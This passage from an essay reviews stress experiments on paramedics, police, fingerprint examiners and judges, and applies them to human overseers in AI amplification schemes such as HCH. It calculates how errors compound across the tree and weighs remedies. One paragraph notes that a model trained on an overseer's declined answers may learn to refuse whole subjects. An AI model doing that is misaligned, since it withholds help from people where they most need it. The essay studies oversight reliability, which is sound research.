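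There is less evidence about routine steps. In a driving simulator, 36 paramedic students made no more mistakes overall after a stressful medical scenario than before it, but they made three critical mistakes more often, including driving without a seat belt, which is a very routine step to miss. However, every student did the unstressed drive first, so some may have been less careful because it was their second turn in the simulator. The study also compared many kinds of mistake, so a few may have increased by chance. Even so, the result casts doubt on the idea that stress never disturbs routine steps.

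The paramedics' losses and the apparent improvement among fingerprint examiners are compatible, because the tasks and stressors were very different. An examiner compares two images that stay on the screen, whereas someone calculating a dose must remember intermediate results between steps, and stress tends to impair working memory when people must manipulate the information they are holding in mind. The stressors also differed in how demanding they were. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, discusses a similar conflict in research on stress and memory for events, and suggests that laboratory stress is usually mild or moderate, while simulations of real work are more involved and require people to make decisions and respond as they would on duty.

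### Police officers under fire

Nieuwenhuys, Savelsbergh and Oudejans (2012), in *Shoot or don't shoot?*, tested 36 police officers with videos of suspects who appeared suddenly. Some suspects had a gun and fired, and others had no gun and surrendered. The officers had to shoot only the armed suspects. Each officer took the test with and without a device that could shoot small plastic bullets back at them.

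The officers were more inclined to shoot when they were anxious about being hit. An officer in that state may respond to more armed suspects in time, but will also shoot more people who are surrendering. Because the experiment included situations in which shooting was wrong, it provides better evidence about mistaken shootings than the fingerprint studies do about false matches.

Anxiety made the police officers more inclined to act, while the stressed people in Almazrouei's experiment became less willing to commit to a conclusion on the hardest prints. One reason may be that an examiner has a safe answer available and an officer facing a suspect does not. An officer who waits for more information may get shot, and so has a reason to treat an unclear movement as a threat. The examiners also had far more time. These differences could explain the results even if stress doesn't make people generally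 bolder or more cautious, but no experiment has varied them in the same group of professionals.

In *Effects of threat, trait anxiety and state anxiety on police officers' actions*, Renden, Landman and colleagues (2017) observed officers making arrests. The officers' choice of action to control the suspect depended on the level of threat, not on their anxiety. But officers who were more anxious communicated less well, used less appropriate force and carried out their techniques less skilfully. This suggests that anxious officers may still choose a suitable action but perform it badly. Poor performance could also cause anxiety, since officers have good reason to become anxious when they see an arrest going wrong.

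### Practising under threat

Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans (2011), in *Training with anxiety*, tested whether practising under threat could stop anxiety from making police officers shoot less accurately. The 27 officers did a shooting exercise against an opponent who sometimes fired back with cartridges of coloured soap. At first, all of them shot less accurately when the opponent could hit them. One group then practised against an opponent who fired back, and the other practised without that threat. In the test after training, anxiety no longer reduced the accuracy of the officers who had practised under threat.

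The officers already knew how to use a gun, but in the first test they still shot less accurately when someone shot at them. Practice under threat then removed this loss, at least in the short term and for the exercise they had practised. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because each group had only about 13 officers and the opponent in the test used the same soap cartridges as in training. The officers may have become used to this particular threat without getting better at handling fear in general.

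Their training also improved only their aim. This does not show that they would be less likely to shoot a person who was surrendering, because that decision depends on how they interpret what they see. Testing whether training improves that decision would require practice with both armed and surrendering suspects, and then a test with new scenes and a different threat. If the officers improved only on scenes like those they had practised, the training would have protected a skill rather than their judgement.

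Comparisons between experts and novices are weaker evidence that training protects people. The fingerprint examiners' confidence and speed changed less under stress than the novices', but examiners choose their profession, and those who cannot bear the pressure may leave it. The novices also had a different incentive, because they were paid to take part and may have wanted to finish quickly. The difference could come from training, the kind of person who becomes and remains an examiner, or how much each group cared about the task.

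Some researchers argue that employers should not try to remove all stress. According to Medical Xpress (2024), a framework by Almazrouei and others recommends that forensic laboratories speak of "managing" or "optimising" stress, since some kinds can have positive effects on experts. In the podcast, Almazrouei gave reasonable deadlines as an example of useful pressure and office politics as an example of harmful pressure. The distinction is plausible, but he also said that most advice on managing stress in forensic science relies on opinions, anecdotes and self-reports. The experiment by Nieuwenhuys and Oudejans is more persuasive because it changed how people trained and then measured their performance.

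### Judges after a football defeat

Judges have long training and make serious decisions, but their sentences can vary with events unrelated to the case. Eren and Mocan (2018), in *Emotional Judges and Unlucky Juveniles*, examined every juvenile court decision in a US state between 1996 and 2012 and compared the sentences with the results of a prominent college football team. They assumed that an unexpected defeat upsets many people in the state, including judges.

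According to the ABA Journal's *Louisiana juveniles got longer sentences after unexpected LSU football losses, study finds*, which describes an earlier version of the paper, the average sentence was 513 days, counting both probation and custody. In the week after Louisiana State University's football team unexpectedly lost, sentences were about 35 days (7%) longer. When the team had been among the country's top ten, the increase was 63 days.

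Sentences did not get shorter after unexpected wins or longer after defeats in games that were expected to be close. This supports the idea that disappointment affected sentencing, and not simply excitement or a late night after the game. The increase was larger, at 74 days, when the judge had attended the university, which suggests that the judge's own reaction mattered, although lawyers or young defendants who follow football might also have been affected. Eren and Mocan did not measure how any judge felt, so their evidence about emotion is indirect.

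The study measures the severity of sentences and cannot show whether they became less accurate, because there is no known correct number of days for a young person who has stolen a car. If judges were usually too lenient, an extra 35 days could bring some sentences closer to the appropriate length under the law. The inconsistency is still a fault. If two identical cases get different sentences because of a football result, at least one of those sentences must be wrong.

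The extra time also fell disproportionately on Black defendants. This resembles Bodenhausen's finding that angry people rely more on stereotypes, though a judge whose team has just lost may be sad rather than angry, and sadness did not have that effect in his experiment. Someone who checked only average severity would see a modest increase of 35 days and miss that Black defendants bore most of it.

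Legal training evidently did not prevent this effect. Practice can only correct mistakes that people can notice, so sentencing may be harder to protect than shooting. An officer who misses a target finds out immediately, while a judge who adds a month to a sentence after a football game may never learn that the game affected the decision.

### Whether experts notice the change

Experts who knew when stress was affecting them could stop or ask a colleague to check their work, but forensic workers disagree about whether it affects them at all. *Feeling Stress at Work?* (Almazrouei, Dror and Morgan, 2021) studied stress and support among forensic examiners. Almazrouei said in the podcast that some practitioners thought stress affected their judgements, some thought it did not, and others were unsure. A 2025 review, *Burnout Syndrome in forensic medicine and its association with vicarious trauma*,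 cites a finding that 39% of workers believed stress influenced their decisions.

These surveys measure beliefs, and either group could be mistaken. Someone who feels terrible during a difficult case may wrongly assume that their judgement suffered, while someone who feels calm may not notice that they have started to declare matches on weaker evidence. Even an accurate belief that stress affects one's work is little help to someone who cannot tell which decisions it affected.

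The fingerprint experiment hints that experts may not notice when stress affects their judgement. Stress appears to have changed the examiners' answers but had little effect on their confidence. If their judgements did improve or become more cautious, their overall confidence did not reflect it. But overall confidence is a crude measure, because an examiner could become more confident about the easy prints and less confident about the hard ones without changing the average. Choosing "inconclusive" more often might even show that examiners were well aware of what they could not judge.

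A proper test would have examiners rate their confidence in each decision, with and without stress, and then choose a few decisions to recheck. If they could still tell which answers were doubtful, they would mostly choose mistakes. If stress made them worse at judging their own work, as hydrocortisone did in the small experiment on perception, they would recheck more answers that were already right. Experimenters could give the same test to paramedics calculating doses, where each calculation has one right answer and an error could harm a patient.

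## What this implies for an overseer's answers

An overseer would differ from the people in these experiments in several ways. She would usually be alone with a text. She might have hours to think, with notes and AI assistants to help her, and her distress would come from the question itself.

### From the laboratory to the desk

An overseer who reads alone should lose less accuracy than people do after an interview, unless someone is scoring her answers. Text can still cause some stress. In *Impact of Stress Induced by Public Health Emergency on Human-AI Interaction*, Yang, Zhu and Rau (2026) gave 36 people a short description of an emergency during the COVID-19 pandemic and asked them to spend three minutes imagining they were in it. Those who read the most severe version felt worse afterwards, and their skin conductance, a measure of sweating, rose.

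Having a decision to make may also protect people slightly. In a 221-person experiment in *The role of decision making*, negative feelings rose more in people who only looked at disturbing images than in people who had to make decisions about the content. The paper's other two experiments compared judging an image's content with judging its composition. Judging the content led to fewer intrusive memories in one experiment and made no difference in the other.

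Time to think should reduce the loss further, and the evidence for this is better. In the experiment by Doroc and colleagues, students got 89.7% of the easier packing problems and 69.4% of the harder ones right. Among the 27 whose cortisol clearly responded to the interview, a cortisol increase one standard deviation larger went with accuracy 1.7 percentage points lower. The loss was 4.5 points on problems where they used all 40 seconds, but only 0.7 points, which could easily be chance, when they answered sooner. This comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment that varied the deadline, because the researchers thought of it after seeing the data and had not randomly chosen which problems would run out of time.

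When time ran out, students with more cortisol also became more likely to answer that no combination of items would reach the target. An overseer checking a plan for dangerous flaws could make a similar mistake by treating an unfinished search as evidence that there are none.

The time an overseer would have depends on the scheme. In the example that paulfchristiano discussed, each copy thinks for a day, which is long enough for most acute stress to pass. But the commenter who proposed the example doubted that a day is enough even to become fluent in calculus. Someone with a day to do a week's work may feel as rushed as a student with 40 seconds. In cheaper versions, a hired worker thinks about each question only briefly.

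Notes should reduce the part of the loss that comes from working memory, because stress mainly makes it harder to update what one has in mind, and a written list stays the same until someone edits it. Assistants can take over some of the steps, but a stressed overseer may not make full use of this help. *Acute Psychosocial Stress Increases Cognitive-Effort Avoidance* tested 40 people with and without stress on a task that let them choose how much mental effort to put in, and they avoided effort more when stressed. Such an overseer might skip the notes and accept whatever an assistant tells her.

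Her distress would be mostly integral, which probably makes the loss larger, though the evidence on this is mixed.

She would also read such material for months, whereas most volunteers come to a laboratory once or twice. Cook and Cai (2022), in *Awe Versus Aww*, had over 300 experienced content moderators judge 200 invented social media posts. The longer people had worked as moderators, the stronger their negative experience. *I've Seen Enough* (2025) surveyed 166 moderators at an international contractor about post-traumatic stress and depression, but did not measure the accuracy of their decisions. Long exposure could therefore increase the loss of accuracy, but nobody can yet say by how much.

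### Checking an AI's advice while upset

No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have put people under stress and then measured how accurately they check an AI's advice or label data. The experiment by Yang and colleagues comes closest. After reading about the emergency, people solved 15 problems about life in quarantine, such as which supplies to buy. For each one, they chose one of four options, saw an AI adviser's recommendation, and could then change their choice.

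The most stressed group trusted the adviser less, rating it 3.7 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.7 in the least stressed group, but they did not follow its advice significantly less often. When they were buying supplies for a group of people and the adviser disagreed with them, they switched to its choice 55% of the time, compared with 30% in the least stressed group. With only 12 participants per group, this difference could be due to chance. But half of the most stressed group said in interviews that they had relied on the adviser for these decisions because they believed it knew better than they did what most people need. An overseer who says she distrusts her assistants might still defer to them when other people's welfare is at stake. The problems had no right answers, so the experiment cannot show whether deferring made the decisions better or worse.

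In *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions with Automation*, McGuire and Bernkopf used the Trier interview and a task in which people learned a pattern with advice from two AI partners, one reliable and one unreliable. Stress affected how people relied on the reliable partner, but the chance to earn money affected it more. Stress had little or no effect on how they treated the unreliable partner, which is mildly reassuring because an overseer does most harm by accepting bad advice. Researchers disagree about whether to expect stress to increase or decrease reliance. Yang and colleagues predicted that stress would make people follow an AI less, while *Stress-Triggered Automation Reliance*, a student project, predicts that it will make them comply more.

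Experiments on pressure without distress give some reason for optimism. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *Raising the Stakes*, concluded that performance pressure improved the decisions that crowdworkers made with AI advice. In another paper with the same main title, *Raising the Stakes* (2025), people making diagnoses with AI support took longer when the stakes were higher (d = 0.44), though they trusted the AI about as much. Taking longer should help, because according to *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), people follow AI advice less blindly when they have enough time to consider it. But people under this kind of pressure want to do well and have nothing to fear, so these findings may not apply to someone who has just read about a massacre.

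### One answer built from ten

Small losses can add up when an answer depends on many others. The numbers below are illustrative but close to those Doroc and colleagues found.

Suppose that an overseer answers 90% of questions correctly when calm and 88% when stressed. A final answer needs ten correct sub-answers, each from a separate copy of her (a node in the tree), and mistakes in different nodes are independent. The final answer is then right 34.9% of the time (0.9¹⁰) if every node is calm, 34.1% if one is stressed, and 27.9% if all ten are.

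If three copies answer each subquestion by majority vote and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when the copies are calm and 4.0% when they are stressed. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't reduce the error rate.

| How the tree gets each sub-answer | All nodes calm | One of ten stressed | All ten stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One copy answers | 34.9% | 34.1% | 27.9% |
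| Three copies vote, with independent mistakes | 75.3% | 74.4% | 66.7% |
| Three copies vote, with identical mistakes | 34.9% | 34.1% | 27.9% |

The example is harsh because it assumes that a single wrong sub-answer ruins the result. In practice, a copy higher in the tree might notice that two sub-answers contradict each other and ask again. But the example shows that whether the copies make the same mistakes can matter far more than whether they are stressed.

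### Whether the mistakes cancel out

One position is that a small, temporary loss of accuracy hardly matters. Even the calm tree without voting fails about two times in three, so ordinary mistakes are a much bigger problem than stress. A scheme has to tolerate a 10% error rate to work at all, and one that does will probably tolerate 12%. When mistakes are independent, a completely stressed tree with voting does almost twice as well as a calm one without it.

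The opposing position is that distress is concentrated in certain questions. If distress lowers the overseer's accuracy from 90% to 88%, and one question in 20 is upsetting, average accuracy falls only to 89.9%, which nobody would notice. But a question about preventing a biological attack may split into ten subquestions that are all upsetting, and the overseer's accuracy would then be 88% on every one. The drop would also be hard to confirm. Detecting it with a probability of 80% would take about 3,800 upsetting questions and as many equally hard ordinary ones.

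The clustering alone doesn't show that the copies will all make the same mistakes, though people who hold this second view sometimes conclude that it does. If stress makes the overseer lose track at random points, three attempts at an upsetting question will usually go wrong in different places, and voting will still help. Parslow and Rose's distinction between noise and a real shift applies here too, because voting removes noise but not a shift.

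The experiments include both kinds of mistake. Missing a match in the n-back task is probably close to random. But cortisol pushed men towards the tempting answer to the bat-and-ball question, and people with severe health anxiety looked mainly for signs of illness. If an overseer's fear draws her towards one particular wrong answer, her copies will tend to give it too. If each copy chooses it 60% of the time, a majority of three will choose it about 65% of the time, so voting makes the result slightly worse.

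In HCH as Christiano defined it, each copy imitates Hugh perfectly, so asking the same question three times in the same circumstances should produce the same answer each time. A commenter on Christiano's post pointed out that different branches of the tree might prove the same lemma thousands of times. If Hugh gets that lemma wrong because it upsets him, the mistake will appear in every branch that needs the lemma.

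Some people who work on these schemes reply that the "human" in HCH need not be one person. In practice it would more likely be a group of researchers with software and outside advice, or whatever process produces the training data. This is a good reply to the worry about a single rattled individual, because a colleague who finds the subject less upsetting may notice what the others missed, and stress does not affect a program that checks calculations. But the team would need members who react differently and who form their own opinions before they talk. The tree would also consist of copies of that team, so a mistake the whole team makes would still be repeated throughout.

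### What a model learns from the answers

A model that learns to imitate the overseer can reproduce the effects of stress without being under stress itself. Upsetting questions contain recognisable words and subjects, which the model can learn to associate with the overseer's flawed answers. If the overseer tends to stop early on questions about torture, the training data will contain incomplete answers about torture, and the model may learn to give them whenever the subject comes up. The overseer might recover within an hour or two, but the model will keep the pattern until someone corrects the data and retrains it.

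The pattern could also spread in amplification. One model learns which subquestions the overseer asks, so it could learn to generate too few. Another becomes her assistant in the next round and could give her incomplete answers to build on, even when she is calm. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) describes the general problem that wrong labels in training data can spread errors and introduce bias.

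Random mistakes are less dangerous than consistent ones. If the overseer answers many similar questions and is right 88% of the time, a model that learns her most common answer may be more accurate than she is. But if she makes the same mistake most of the time, the model will learn it.

A person's state can leave a pattern in the labels they give. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) reports on three people, probably tired rather than stressed, who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At the start, they gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average, and by the sixth or seventh batch this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. The increase was consistent for two of the three. Agreement between the labellers fell most steeply in the later batches, where long runs of one label became more common. The texts in those batches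 may also have differed, but a project could still use the average run length, which is easy to calculate, to find answers that need checking.

### What the remedies cost

The easiest remedy is a pause. Performance may suffer for most of an hour after a stressful interview, so a break of about an hour is a sensible precaution when the stress came from something other than the question. The overseer's feelings are a poor guide to when she should return. In the experiment by Doroc and colleagues, the stressed students no longer felt significantly worse 45 minutes after the interview began than in the control session, but their cortisol was still higher at 65 minutes. A pause will help less when the question itself is upsetting, and each one takes up about an eighth of a working day to recover perhaps two percentage points.

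Attempts to make people feel better more quickly have been disappointing. Cook and Cai showed moderators pictures of baby animals or beautiful landscapes during their breaks and found little benefit. *No evidence of protection* (2026) tested online advice to imagine bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. It found no sign that the advice reduced intrusive thoughts in 202 people who viewed graphic images. Both experiments aimed to reduce distress, so they do not rule out that a break helps people think.

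Written notes target the best-supported impairment, because an overseer who lists four conditions and ticks off each one does not have to keep updating them in her head. Notes alone will not stop her from settling on the first plausible answer, but requiring her to write down a second candidate and the strongest evidence against the first might. These steps take a few minutes per question and some effort, which stressed people tend to avoid, so the form should probably require them. None of the experiments described here tested whether notes reduce the effect of stress, so the case for them rests on what kind of thinking stress impairs.

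A second reader can catch mistakes of either kind unless both readers make the same ones, so much of the benefit disappears if the second reader is a copy of the first. The second reader should answer before seeing the first answer. In the face-matching experiments in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people's accuracy fell steeply when an AI gave them a wrong prediction. The paper cites preliminary evidence that people rely less on wrong advice if they make their own decision before seeing the AI's. A human colleague's answer might influence a reader in the same way. Having everything read twice roughly doubles the work and exposes another person to the material.

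Declining to answer keeps some bad answers out of the training data, but also many good ones. In the illustrative example, an overseer who declines 100 upsetting questions avoids 12 mistakes, only two of which were due to stress, and gives up 88 correct answers. That is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does much more harm than no answer, or if she is so distressed that her accuracy has fallen much further. The model may also learn to decline whole subjects, including those where people most need its help. Christiano acknowledged a similar trade-off when he wrote that a more guarded human makes the system less capable, though more likely to reflect that person's interests. The overseer could lose fewer good answers by answering and marking the question for someone else to check.

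People proposed short messages between nodes as a defence against arguments that change someone's goals, and they could also reduce distress. A copy who is asked how long a chemical takes to evaporate need not know that the parent question concerns a gas attack. But context often determines what a question means. Someone who translates "kick the bucket" one word at a time will miss that it means "die", and a copy who sees only part of a question may also take it too literally.

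Shorter messages also require more nodes in the tree, and each node can make a mistake. If the ten subquestions became 20 and the copies were still right 90% of the time, the final answer would be right only 12.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for the stressed tree. To match the calm tree with ten nodes, the copies would have to get 94.9% of the smaller questions right. Splitting questions to spare the overseer's feelings makes sense only if the smaller questions are also considerably easier to answer.
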